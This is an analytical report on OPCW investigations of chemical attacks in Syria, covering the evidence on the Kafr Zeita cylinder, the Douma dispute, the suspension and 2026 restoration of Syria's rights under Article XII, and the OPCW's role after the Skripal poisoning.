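The brass valve showed whether the cylinder had released chlorine gas or somebody had poured bleach or acid over an empty one. Yellow brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and chlorine gas strips zinc from the surface, leaving a reddish layer of copper. The valve was 62 per cent copper inside but 94 to 96 per cent copper at the surface. In a laboratory experiment, chlorine gas turned fresh brass red-brown within 30 minutes. Bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid caused only slight browning within 24 hours. On this evidence, pouring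 bleach or acid over an empty cylinder could not have produced the colour in the photographs.

The colour also helped to date the release. The brass was still a vivid red-brown in photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack. On the cylinder from Saraqib, the brass was red-brown less than 12 hours after that attack, but corrosion had covered it when inspectors photographed it 14 days later. The team concluded that the Kafr Zeita cylinder had released its gas recently, not in an old attack. A single comparison cylinder is weak evidence for dating a release, and it cannot distinguish a release the previous evening from one a few days before. The team addressed this by checking for reports of other chlorine cylinder attacks nearby in the relevant period, and found none.

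The team argued that faking the whole pattern would have required skilled chemists and several chemicals. This is persuasive against a fake made with an empty cylinder, but it does not rule out a simpler fraud, in which someone brought a full chlorine cylinder to the valley and broke it open. To exclude that, the investigators needed evidence that the cylinder had fallen from the sky.

In March 2026 the Secretariat corrected what the report said about markings stamped on the cylinder, which included the symbol for chlorine and a manufacturer's name. The team had cited the markings as support for its conclusion about the cylinder's contents. The OPCW (2026) clarified that it had listed them only as a description and that they did not indicate the cylinder's origin or contents. The correction barely weakens the finding, because the laboratory results identify chlorine without relying on the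 markings.

### From the cylinder to the helicopter

A ballistics expert simulated impacts on rocky ground and found that the damage matched a collision at 120 metres per second, nose first and within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the slope. The site had no tall buildings nearby, and the valley's ridge was only 20 to 30 metres above its floor. An object dropped 30 metres hits the ground at about 24 metres per second, a fifth of the necessary speed. The Fact-Finding Mission had found no traces of explosives on the cylinder, and the expert thought that reproducing the damage artificially would have been extremely difficult.

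The cylinder was also too big to fire from any weapon known to have been used in the war. A gun would have needed a barrel five to ten times wider than that of modern mobile artillery, and the cylinder's base had no sign of a rocket motor. Metal remnants near the point of impact came from a frame with fins, which would have helped the cylinder fall nose first.

A second expert ran more than 40,000 simulated drops to find out which aircraft could have produced the impact. A slow helicopter could have done it from above 800 metres, and a fast one from above 550 metres. An aeroplane could have done it only by flying unusually slowly, below 150 metres and in one particular direction. Twenty witnesses reported seeing or hearing a helicopter, and none described the flight path an aeroplane would have needed. The team concluded that the crew of an Mi-8/17, a Soviet-designed transport helicopter,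 had pushed the cylinder out of the cargo bay.

Some of the witness evidence conflicts with the team's timeline. The team put sunset at 18:16 and the attack between 19:00 and 19:40, but at least 14 witnesses described a yellow cloud lit by the setting sun. The team did not explain the discrepancy. The witnesses probably misremembered this detail when they recalled the attack years later, since the first social media alert appeared at 19:17.

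To find where the helicopter came from, the team started with the 13 airfields within range. It ruled out six because they were held by opposition forces, which had no crewed aircraft, and Aleppo's airport because it was too close to the fighting there and too far from Kafr Zeita. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17 helicopters at only four of the remaining six: Hama, Shayrat, T4 and Humaymim. Witness statements, including those of at least five lookouts on duty around Hama, pointed to the Hama airfield, and former pilots and military experts supported that conclusion.

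This last step is the weakest part of the case. The new Syrian authorities supplied flight records for Hama on the day of the attack, which show no matching take-off. Experts told the team that Syria might have left a chemical mission out of its records for secrecy. That is plausible, but it means the records could only have supported the finding, not weakened it. The team also received recordings, supposedly of the pilot talking to flight control at Hama, but could not verify them.

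Russia flew the same type of helicopter in Syria at the time, and the two countries' air forces controlled the airspace over Kafr Zeita. The team found no information that anyone other than the Syrian air force had operated the one used in this attack. It held Syria responsible partly because it had already attributed three attacks with similar chlorine cylinders to Syrian helicopters.

The team used that pattern in another argument against staging. Kafr Zeita was the first known attack with this design of cylinder, frame and fins, which later became standard in attacks that the team attributed to Syria. Someone faking an attack in 2016 would probably have copied an existing Syrian weapon, and could hardly have guessed the design of a future one. The argument is clever, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the later attacks were staged too, and for them the impact damage is better evidence.

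The Tiger Forces, an elite unit of the Syrian army, controlled the helicopter. The team had information that the high command had delegated authority to field commanders to use chlorine, and it found no sign that a rogue unit had acted alone. But it could not establish who had given the order. In its first report, it had also been unable to establish who had given the orders.

### Five reports, and nine years for the slowest

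The table sets out the five reports. The dates run from the attack to publication, and the casualty figures are the team's.

| Attack | Chemical | Casualties | Party named | Report | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin on 24 and 30 March, chlorine on 25 March | At least 16, 30 and 60 people affected | Syrian air force | April 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | 12 named people affected | Syrian air force | April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
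| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | 43 named people killed, dozens affected | Syrian air force | January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | 11 named people affected | Islamic State | February 2024 | 8 years 5 months |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | 35 named people injured, dozens affected | Syrian air force | January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

The two-stage system accounts for much of the delay. The Fact-Finding Mission did not report on the 2016 attack at Kafr Zeita until January 2022, and the team could not open a case before then. The team started its investigation in March 2024 and took 21 months. More than seven of the nine years between the attack and the team's report had therefore passed before anyone at the OPCW began trying to identify the attacker. The team's first report, on Ltamenah, was much quicker. The Syrian government was still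 in power, and the OPCW's governing bodies used the findings against it. The report on Kafr Zeita came out more than a year after that government had fallen.

In the Marea case, the team found that Islamic State had fired artillery shells filled with sulfur mustard. The OPCW's announcement that it had identified the group, which it calls ISIL, is on its *Fact-Finding Mission (FFM)* news page. Defenders of the team can cite this case as evidence that it does not automatically blame the Syrian government, but the case is only modest evidence of impartiality because no government had an interest in protecting Islamic State.

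### The dispute over Douma

Douma has been the most contested of the five investigations, and some of the criticism came from the OPCW's own inspectors. After the attack on 7 April 2018, inspectors found one yellow cylinder on the roof terrace of an apartment building where dozens of people had died, and another on a bed in a second building, beneath a hole in the roof. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and said the chemical was likely chlorine.

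Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector with an engineering background, had reached a different view in an assessment that leaked in May 2019. He judged it more probable that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. If he was right, the attack was probably staged, because the rebels held Douma and the government could have reached those roofs only from the air.

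The other dissenter, Brendan Whelan, had complained internally in June 2018 that a revised draft of the mission's interim report misrepresented the evidence. He objected that laboratories had found chlorinated compounds only in very small amounts and that the symptoms seen in videos did not match chlorine poisoning. According to leaked minutes of a meeting that month, toxicologists had similar doubts about the symptoms.

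The OPCW commissioned an inquiry into the leaks and published the results in February 2020. The investigators concluded that both men had breached their duty of confidentiality. They said Henderson had played a minor supporting role and was not a member of the Fact-Finding Mission, which he disputed. They found that Whelan had never gone to Douma and had left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. Arias said the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

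The confidentiality inquiry helps to show how much each man knew, but it did not test their technical arguments, and the engineer could be right about the crater even if his role was minor.

The third report, in January 2023, found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian helicopter from Dumayr airbase had dropped both cylinders. The Investigation and Identification Team had spent two years on the case with new experts, and had examined the claim that someone planted the cylinders. According to the team, the cylinder on the terrace ruptured and rapidly filled the building below with chlorine at a very high concentration. This offers an answer to Whelan's objection about the symptoms, because chlorine at such levels can disable people much faster than a smaller dose. The OPCW later noted that the Douma cylinders, like the one from Kafr Zeita, lacked a protective cap over the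 valve, whose absence would have made it easier for the gas to escape.

The OPCW has not given a satisfactory public explanation of why the Fact-Finding Mission's final report did not mention the doubts that the toxicologists had expressed in June 2018. Inspectors never examined the bodies, so no autopsy has confirmed how the victims died. The cylinders remained in Syria, and in 2021 the Syrian government reported that an Israeli air strike had destroyed them. Nobody can now take fresh samples from them, which the team was able to do with the cylinder from Kafr Zeita.

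Even so, the third report offers the better account of what happened. Anyone who believes the attack was staged has to explain how 43 people died in the building, and no well-supported alternative has emerged. The dissenters have a stronger case about the OPCW's conduct. The organisation would have done better to publish the disagreement in 2019 and answer it at once. Instead, outsiders learned of it from leaks and waited almost four years for a detailed response.

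### The legal status of a finding

The team's coordinator said when presenting the first report that its task was to make findings of fact, not of law (OPCW, 2020). A finding is neither a criminal verdict nor a formal determination that a state has violated the Convention.

The team says only what happened and who did it, and leaves the Council and the Conference to decide whether this amounts to non-compliance. The distinction can sound artificial, because if a Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine on people, Syria broke the Convention. But it means that a government accused in a detailed official report faces no legal consequence unless enough other governments vote for one.

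### The Office of Special Missions

On 1 June 2025 Arias moved the work into a new Office of Special Missions, which combined the Syrian activities of the Fact-Finding Mission, the Investigation and Identification Team, and the team that checks whether Syria has declared all its chemical weapons. The three teams made their first joint trip to Syria that month. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025), Arias said the office would make these investigations more efficient and prepare the Secretariat for new requests elsewhere. Over the previous decade, the Secretariat had also carried out unusual missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia and Britain.

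The change has good practical reasons behind it. The same Syrian official, document or storage site may be useful to all three groups, and one office can deal more easily with Syria's new government. The disadvantage is that the people who establish whether an attack took place now work more closely with those who identify the culprit. Separate teams gave the evidence a second look, and the OPCW will need to preserve that independence inside a shared office. The reorganisation did not give the Secretariat any new power to name perpetrators outside Syria.

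The Secretariat has had a continuous presence in Damascus since October 2025. That December, its staff collected samples at a site near Aleppo and asked the Syrian authorities for information on the three attacks remaining from the 2019 list, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). All three took place in April 2014, and they include the earlier attack on Kafr Zeita.

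## How Syria's voting rights were suspended and restored

In April 2020, the investigators blamed the Syrian air force for the Ltamenah attacks. A year later the Conference responded by suspending three of Syria's rights, the first such penalty in the OPCW's history. The Council restored them in July 2026, nineteen months after President Assad fell, although Syria had not met the conditions the Conference had set.

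### The steps in Article XII

*Article XII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the penalties. The Council first asks a member to fix a compliance problem by a set date. If the member fails, the Council can recommend action to the Conference, which may then restrict or suspend the member's rights and privileges "until it undertakes the necessary action to conform with its obligations".

If a banned activity could seriously damage the treaty's object and purpose, the Conference may also recommend collective measures, such as export bans, for all members to take. In cases of particular gravity, it "shall" bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The treaty makes this referral compulsory, but the members decide whether a case is grave enough.

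Under the paragraph on suspension, members penalise a state for missing a deadline, not for the attack. A government that used sarin and then met every demand on time would keep its vote. Suspension therefore serves more to bring a state back into compliance than to punish the attack.

The Conference can adopt collective measures or refer a case to the UN with two-thirds of the votes cast, even if the Council has not made a request, set a deadline or made a recommendation. A suspension requires at least 28 of the Council's 41 members to act first.

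Article VIII, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, rules out expulsion. This makes sense in a disarmament treaty because an expelled state would lose its vote but would also no longer have to declare its weapons, destroy them or admit inspectors.

### From the Ltamenah report to the suspension

On 9 July 2020, the Council responded to the Ltamenah report by giving Syria 90 days to complete three measures, which the OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2* (2020) sets out. Syria had to declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah. It had to declare all its remaining chemical weapons, including sarin and any chlorine not meant for lawful purposes, and its production facilities. It also had to resolve every outstanding issue about the declaration it had made on joining the Convention.

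Twenty-nine members voted for the decision, three voted against and nine abstained, according to The Trench. That was one more vote than the 28 needed.

The Council also recommended in advance that the Conference take action under Article XII at its next session if the Director-General reported that Syria had failed to complete the measures. The supporters therefore did not need a second Council vote, in which losing two votes would have defeated them.

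On 20 July Arias wrote to Syria's deputy foreign minister, Faisal Mekdad, explaining what Syria had to do and offering the Secretariat's help. By 14 October, a week after the deadline, he had received no reply, and he reported that day that Syria had completed none of the three measures.

Syria was unlikely to comply, because its government had always denied using chemical weapons and could not declare where it had made the Ltamenah bombs without admitting that it had lied. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* describes this as a choice between confessing and continuing the lie.

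The Conference met on 30 November 2020, but because of the coronavirus pandemic it dealt mainly with the budget and left most other business until April. On 12 April 2021, eight days before it met again, the Investigation and Identification Team published its second report, which blamed the Syrian air force for the chlorine attack on Saraqib. France then introduced a draft decision on behalf of 46 states. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that negotiations on a consensus text failed. The Conference voted on 21 April, with 87 states supporting the suspension, 15 opposing it and 34 abstaining.

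The table shows how long each step took, counting from the last of the three attacks.

| Date | Step | Months since the attacks (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2017 | Last of the three Ltamenah attacks | 0 |
| 27 June 2018 | Conference creates the power to attribute | 15 |
| June 2019 | Investigation and Identification Team starts work | 27 |
| 8 April 2020 | Team names the Syrian air force | 36 |
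| 9 July 2020 | Council sets a 90-day deadline | 39 |
| 14 October 2020 | Director-General reports that Syria has met none of the demands | 42 |
| 21 April 2021 | Conference suspends Syria's rights | 49 |

The suspension came about 49 months after the attacks and 12 months after the report. About three-quarters of the delay came before the OPCW had named anyone, and for the first 15 months the Secretariat had no power to do so. In the final year, the Council took about three months to act, Arias reported on the deadline three months later, and the Conference voted six months after that. Without the pandemic, the Conference could probably have voted in December 2020. Quicker diplomacy in The Hague would have saved some months, but the OPCW could have saved two years if it had had a standing team of investigators in 2017.

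### Who supported the suspension

Eighty-five per cent of the states that voted yes or no supported the suspension. It needed 68 votes and got 87. Syria's foreign ministry answered that only 45 per cent of the OPCW's 193 members had voted in favour, according to Al Bawaba's *Why is Syria Condemning The OPCW?*. Both percentages are correct, but the Convention's voting rules count only yes and no votes.

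The Trench's figures by region give a better idea of where the support came from:

| Regional group | Yes | No | Abstained | Absent or not registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (52 members) | 11 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Asia (56) | 16 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Eastern Europe (23) | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (33) | 14 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Western Europe and others (29) | 28 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

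In every regional group, more states voted for the suspension than against it, which counts against Russia and Syria's claim that the case was a Western campaign. But of the 141 members in Africa, Asia and Latin America, only 41 voted yes and 12 voted no. Most of the others abstained or were absent. The vote shows that few governments were willing to defend Syria, but not that support for punishing it was broad.

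Opposition had also shrunk since the vote on attribution in June 2018. Botswana and the Philippines moved from no to yes, and eight other states that had voted no, including India, South Africa and Sudan, abstained. No state went from yes to no. The votes alone don't explain the shift, but it may have helped that members in 2021 were applying a penalty that had been in the treaty from the beginning, whereas in 2018 they were giving the Secretariat a new and legally disputed power.

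Opponents objected mostly to the process. Syria's delegate, Rania Alrifaiy, called the allegations fabricated and urged members not to let the OPCW become a political tool. Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the Western states' real aim was "regime change". Critics in the Security Council complained that the vote had broken with the OPCW's practice of consensus, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting. But the Convention provides for a vote when consensus fails, and a strict consensus rule would have let Syria block the penalty against it.

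### What Syria lost and what it kept

In the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the Conference suspended Syria's rights:

- to vote in the Conference and the Council;
- to stand for election to the Council; and
- to hold any office in the Conference, the Council or their subsidiary bodies.

Syria remained a member of the OPCW and could still attend meetings and submit documents, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, an article by Abdulghany on the website of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group. Because the Conference suspended only three rights, Syria could also still ask another member to clarify its conduct, request a challenge inspection, seek technical help, and buy chemicals from other members on the same terms as before.

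Syria also remained bound by all its obligations. It still had to declare and destroy its weapons, admit inspectors, cooperate with the Secretariat, pay its dues and refrain from using chemical weapons. The Conference said expressly that the suspension was "without prejudice" to these duties. An offender therefore cannot use a suspension as an excuse to stop cooperating, although Syria was already cooperating little before its suspension.

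### Whether the penalty was only symbolic

Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights* (2021) called the consequences "first and foremost, symbolic" and expected little direct benefit for victims. JURIST's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (2021) also noted that many people saw the vote as symbolic, but it considered the vote a clear signal to the Syrian government.

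The suspension had little material effect. Syria lost no money, trade or aid, and its officials faced no restrictions outside the OPCW. Within the OPCW, it lost one vote out of 193. When the Conference next voted on a penalty for Syria, in November 2023, the result was 69 to 10, and a vote against from Syria would not have changed the outcome.

The ban on joining the Council mattered more in practice. The Council had set its deadline in July 2020 with a single vote to spare, so a seat there can matter far more to an accused government than a vote in the Conference. The ban also kept Syria from judging its own case, as Sudan can while it remains on the Council. This benefit may have been small, because Syria might not have won a seat anyway.

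Supporters of the suspension stressed its political meaning. Britain's ambassador, Joanna Roper, called it "a measured response" that upheld the Convention. Agence Europe's *EU welcomes suspension of Damascus’ voting rights in OPCW* reports that Josep Borrell, then the European Union's foreign policy chief, welcomed it. The EU presented it as a strong message against impunity. Syria Direct also saw value in governments having acted together on Syria at all, after years of Russian and Chinese vetoes in the Security Council.

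The Ltamenah report was only a finding of fact, but in April 2021 the members gave it more legal weight by adopting its conclusion as their own. They condemned the three attacks, giving the time, aircraft and chemical used in each, and concluded that Syria must have failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. After that, Syria was disputing a formal decision of the Conference as well as the findings of investigators whose legitimacy it denied.

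The suspension, however, did not make the Assad government comply. In November 2023, more than two and a half years later, Arias reported that Syria had still not completed any of the three measures. This is unsurprising, because the government would have had to confess to sarin attacks to regain a vote that hardly affected any outcome.

The Conference could have recommended collective measures, a heavier penalty, at the same session in 2021, but it waited another 31 months to do so.

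### The collective measures of November 2023

On 30 November 2023 the Conference recommended collective measures for the first time. Forty-eight countries had proposed the decision, according to the OPCW (2023). The Daily Journal records 69 votes in favour, 10 against and 45 abstentions.

The 69 supporters made up 87 per cent of those voting yes or no, a slightly higher share than in 2021, although there were 18 fewer supporters and 11 more abstentions. They were little more than a third of the whole membership, which would have been far too small a share to pass a decision in the Council.

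In the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use and the Threat of Future Use* (2023), the Conference decided that Syria's continued possession and use of chemical weapons, and its failure to declare and destroy them all, had caused "serious damage to the object and purpose of the Convention". It then recommended three kinds of action:

- Members should stop the supply, sale or transfer to Syria of the precursors, dual-use chemical plants, equipment and technology on a UN list from 2006. This covered direct and indirect transfers, including those by a member's nationals or on its ships and aircraft.
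- They should take any other measures they considered necessary on chemicals in the treaty's Schedules, and on possible means of delivery.
- They should give as much help as possible to criminal investigations of chemical attacks in Syria, and support the UN body that prepares case files on crimes there.

The language on trade closely resembles that of a Security Council sanctions resolution. The Security Council can oblige every state to comply, but the Conference could only "recommend" that its members act, "in accordance with national laws", so a government could ignore the recommendation without breaking any rule.

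It is unclear how many governments changed anything in response to the recommendation. Members did not have to tell the OPCW what they had done. The United States and the European Union already had their own sanctions on Syria, so the recommendation may have added little there. It would have made the most difference in countries without such controls, but many of those had abstained or stayed away from the vote. The measures also had little time to work, because the Assad government fell just over a year later.

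The Conference did ask the Director-General to report every year on any transfers of scheduled chemicals to Syria by other members. The same paragraph also requires the Director-General to report to the Council on transfers of scheduled chemicals to any member that the OPCW identifies in future as responsible for using chemical weapons.

This is one of the few automatic consequences of being named, but it is weak because it can embarrass a state's suppliers without stopping the trade. It also leaves out chlorine, an unscheduled chemical that the investigators found in most of the attacks they attributed to Syria.

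Finally, the Conference sent its decision to the UN under the last paragraph of Article XII and urged the General Assembly and the Security Council to "take appropriate actions". This returned the case to the Security Council, where Russia could veto any sanctions. The members had now used every kind of step that Article XII provides, and none had forced Syria to give up any weapons.

### A new government and an old exit condition

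The Conference had decided that Syria would regain its rights only once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all the measures from July 2020. These included resolving every outstanding issue about its declaration.

After Assad fled in December 2024, the new authorities inherited the suspension along with the country's obligations, because a treaty binds a state whoever governs it. They promised full cooperation when Arias visited Damascus in February 2025. But in July 2025 the official position was still that Syria would regain its rights "only when" it had completed all the measures (OPCW, 2025).

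The new government was willing to disclose the hidden programme but did not know where much of it was. Assad's officials presumably had known but refused to tell. In the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council listed some of the obstacles: missing documents, few people with knowledge of the programme, a shortage of money and equipment, armed groups, and air strikes that had hit suspected sites.

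That decision, which Qatar had submitted, dates from 8 October 2025. Its main purpose was to speed up the destruction of any weapons that inspectors found to be too dangerous to move or impossible to guard, because the normal approval procedure was slow. The Council allowed Syria and the Secretariat to agree on plans for destroying such weapons on the spot and notify the Council afterwards. Syria still had to declare the weapons, the Secretariat had to verify their destruction, and both had to preserve evidence of past attacks.

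The Council also made several gestures towards the new government. It added the words "Assad-Era" to the title of its standing agenda item on Syria, to make clear whose programme it was. It dropped a requirement to inspect two research sites, Barzah and Jamrayah, twice a year, though the Secretariat could still inspect them. It also encouraged the Conference to revisit the suspension if Syria kept making progress.

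The Conference delegated the decision to the Council on 28 November 2025. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) allowed the Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made", without setting a minimum amount of progress. The earlier, stricter test had required the Director-General to report full completion, but the Council's 41 member governments could now use their own judgment.

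The transfer also had practical advantages. Because the Council meets several times a year, Syria did not have to wait until the next annual Conference in November 2026. The Council's voting rule is harder to satisfy, which gave governments with doubts some protection against a hasty decision.

### The weapons Syria had not declared

Inspections under the new government confirmed the OPCW's long-held suspicion that the Assad government's declaration was incomplete. That government had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. By May 2026 the Secretariat had information that more than 100 others might have been involved, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Its teams had visited more than 20 locations since March 2025, taken 19 samples and interviewed former programme experts. They judged that Syria might have to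 declare at least four of the locations they had visited.

One of the discoveries involved buried, decaying barrels. Samples from August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and a substance it breaks down into. The team took four more samples in January 2026, and laboratories found signs of a second agent.

In early May 2026, the Secretariat sent a team to several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. The team found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The Syrian authorities had already handed over 34 sealed boxes of papers in January and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, in March.

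The new authorities failed to secure 75 undeclared cylinders, which disappeared from a location near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the Secretariat. The army opened an investigation. The loss matters to investigators as well as to disarmament officials because the Syrian air force had used cylinders to drop chlorine. The Secretariat's work was also interrupted when threats in the region led its staff to leave Syria on 17 March 2026. They did not return in force until the spring.

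Abdulghany reports that on 15 June 2026 Syria amended its original declaration to add facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites. In doing so, it officially admitted, nearly 13 years after joining the Convention, that the Assad government's declaration had been false.

Destruction began soon afterwards. In August the OPCW verified that Syria had destroyed 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) notes that this was the first such destruction since 2014. In late November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile from the old programme under the Secretariat's verification, according to Shatta's article for the Syrian state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage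 des armes chimiques* (2026).

The Secretariat has yet to visit most of the suspected locations, and Arias estimated that the work in Syria would need about €12.3 million extra in 2027. Abdulghany warns that rushing to destroy dangerous material could harm criminal cases unless teams first document each site and keep samples. The warning is sensible, because a bomb in an army depot may be the best surviving link between an attack and the unit that carried it out.

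### Restoration before completion

On 9 July 2026, exactly six years after setting its 90-day deadline, the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar had submitted the draft decision, which 66 other states co-sponsored. *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), published by Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presented the result as the outcome of Qatar's consultations with members.

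On the same day, the Council approved arrangements for verifying storage sites at Homs and Al Qutayfah, a town 37 kilometres north of Damascus. It also approved plans to destroy part of the newly declared stockpile at Al Qutayfah, including materials for making a nerve agent, according to Newsday.

The OPCW attributed the restoration to a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall, Taha (2026) reports in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. The Council cited the amended declaration, Syria's help with inspections and the first steps towards destruction. It also promised to keep monitoring Syria's progress, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

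Syria would not have met the original test. In late May, Arias had reported that it had completed none of the three measures. The Secretariat had raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration since 2014, and 19 were still open on 29 June, ten days before the vote. Quinn and Masterson also reported 19 open issues for July 2020, though not necessarily the same ones.

The decision was nevertheless reasonable. The Council had acted against a government that used chemical weapons, hid them and kept investigators out. By 2026 Syria was opening its sites and handing over its archives. Continuing the penalty would have punished the new authorities for failing to clear up their predecessors' secrets quickly enough.

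The decision also has a fair basis in the treaty. Under Article XII, a suspension lasts until a state "undertakes the necessary action" to meet its obligations. In 2021 the Conference read this to mean that the state must complete that action, but it can also mean that the state must be genuinely carrying it out. By July 2026 Syria was genuinely carrying it out but had not completed it.

The 2021 test had a design fault that nobody could see while Assad was in power. It measured whether Syria's declaration was complete, but an honest search makes a false declaration look less complete at first. Every bomb the new government helped inspectors find was another item missing from the original declaration. A government that searched half-heartedly could therefore have appeared closer to passing than one that searched well.

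By changing the test, however, the Conference showed that members can replace an exit condition when it becomes inconvenient, and a future offender may hope for the same treatment. The Council in October 2025 and the Conference in November both declared that their decisions set no precedent. These declarations have limited force because another government can still cite the case.

The real protection is the number of votes needed to relax the condition. Assad's government could not have won that change, because only ten states voted on its side in November 2023. Members relaxed the condition after his government had fallen and its successor had let the inspectors in. The case therefore offers little evidence that suspension can persuade a government still in power to comply.

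The members also gave up some leverage. Syria must still meet its obligations and accept inspections, but if it stopped cooperating, the Council would probably have to make a new request and set a new deadline before the Conference could suspend the same rights again.

In 2023 the Conference set no condition for ending the collective measures, and neither the October nor the November 2025 decision mentions them. Abdulghany describes the July 2026 decision as restoring only Syria's institutional rights. The recommendation against supplying Syria with dual-use chemical equipment may therefore still apply, even though the Council has asked members to give Syria equipment for destroying its weapons. Governments can easily work around a recommendation, but the members would have avoided the confusion by saying when it would end.

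Restoring Syria's rights in stages would have worked better than the all-or-nothing test of 2021. The three suspended rights are separate, so the Conference could have attached a different condition to each. Syria might have regained its vote once it gave inspectors access and handed over its documents, and its right to sit on the Council once it settled the 19 remaining issues.

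## The Skripal poisoning: the OPCW identified the substance, and states named and punished Russia

OPCW members have used the penalties in Article XII only against Syria. After a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the OPCW confirmed which chemical had poisoned the victims but did not name the attacker. Britain named Russia, and governments imposed their own penalties on it.

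### Salisbury and Amesbury

Sergei Skripal was a former officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. A Russian court convicted him of treason in 2006 for spying. In 2010 Russia pardoned him and sent him to Britain in a prisoner exchange, and he settled in Salisbury under his own name. The public inquiry's *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025) reconstructs what happened next.

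On Sunday 4 March 2018, Skripal and his daughter Yulia, who had flown in from Moscow the day before, went into the city for lunch and then collapsed on a bench. Doctors first suspected an opiate overdose. Both Skripals were unconscious for a long time but survived. Nick Bailey, a police officer who went to Skripal's house, was also seriously poisoned.

Scientists at Porton Down, a British defence laboratory near Salisbury, identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret from the 1970s. Nerve agents block an enzyme that the body needs to control its nerve signals, and blocking it can slow the heart and stop breathing. A tiny amount on the skin can kill. The scientists found the highest concentrations on the handle of Skripal's front door.

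Almost four months later, in the nearby town of Amesbury, Charlie Rowley gave his partner, Dawn Sturgess, a boxed bottle labelled as Nina Ricci perfume. It contained Novichok. She put some on her wrists on the morning of 30 June, soon collapsed, and died on 8 July, aged 44. Rowley also fell gravely ill but survived. Neither had any connection to Skripal.

Rowley could not reliably remember where he had found the bottle. The city's bins were emptied at least once a week, so Hughes thought Rowley had probably picked the bottle up within days of the Salisbury attack and kept it unopened.

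### How a technical assistance visit works

In mid-March Britain asked the OPCW to collect its own samples and identify the chemical. Britain made the request under Article VIII, paragraph 38(e), which requires the Secretariat to give members technical help, including evaluating chemicals. The OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018) describes the procedure.

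An advance team arrived on 19 March, and the full team worked in Britain from 21 to 23 March. British officials told the team which chemical they had found and shared their data. The team checked the three patients' identities against photo ID and took blood from each. It also collected samples from places likely to be contaminated and asked for portions of the samples the British had already taken so it could check the British results.

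The team sealed its samples and took them to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands. Staff there divided each sample in front of a British expert and gave Britain a portion. Throughout, the team kept a chain of custody, a continuous record of who held each sample. This makes it harder to tamper with the evidence or to claim later that somebody did. The team also used only its own equipment, according to Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, Wilson (2018), in *OPCW Executive Council meeting*.

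The Secretariat then sent the environmental samples to two outside laboratories and the blood samples to two others. It chose them from a network of designated laboratories in member states and regularly tests the skills of the laboratories in that network, as the OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018) explains. Members do not learn which laboratories the Secretariat has picked for a case, which protects the chemists from political pressure. All four detected the nerve agent.

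The report goes to the state that asked for the visit, and other members can see it only if that state agrees. Britain received its report on 11 April and had the Secretariat send the full text to every member, including Russia. The OPCW's public version, *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity, but left out its name and structure, which are in the classified report.

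The experts did not report where the nerve agent had come from or who had used it. Britain had asked only what it was, and the OPCW had no power to attribute attacks until the vote that June. Chemical analysis would probably not have answered those questions anyway. Impurities can help to link a sample to a production method or batch, but the Salisbury agent had almost none. The OPCW would also have needed material from a Russian laboratory to match the agent to it, and Russia had never declared any Novichok. Wilson told the Council that neither Porton Down nor the OPCW had identified the country or laboratory of origin.

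Britain asked for a second visit on 13 July, after Sturgess's death, and the OPCW (2018) again set out only to identify the substance. By then, paragraph 20 of the June decision also allowed Britain to ask for help in identifying the perpetrators. But the Secretariat had barely begun to implement that decision, and British police were already running a large investigation.

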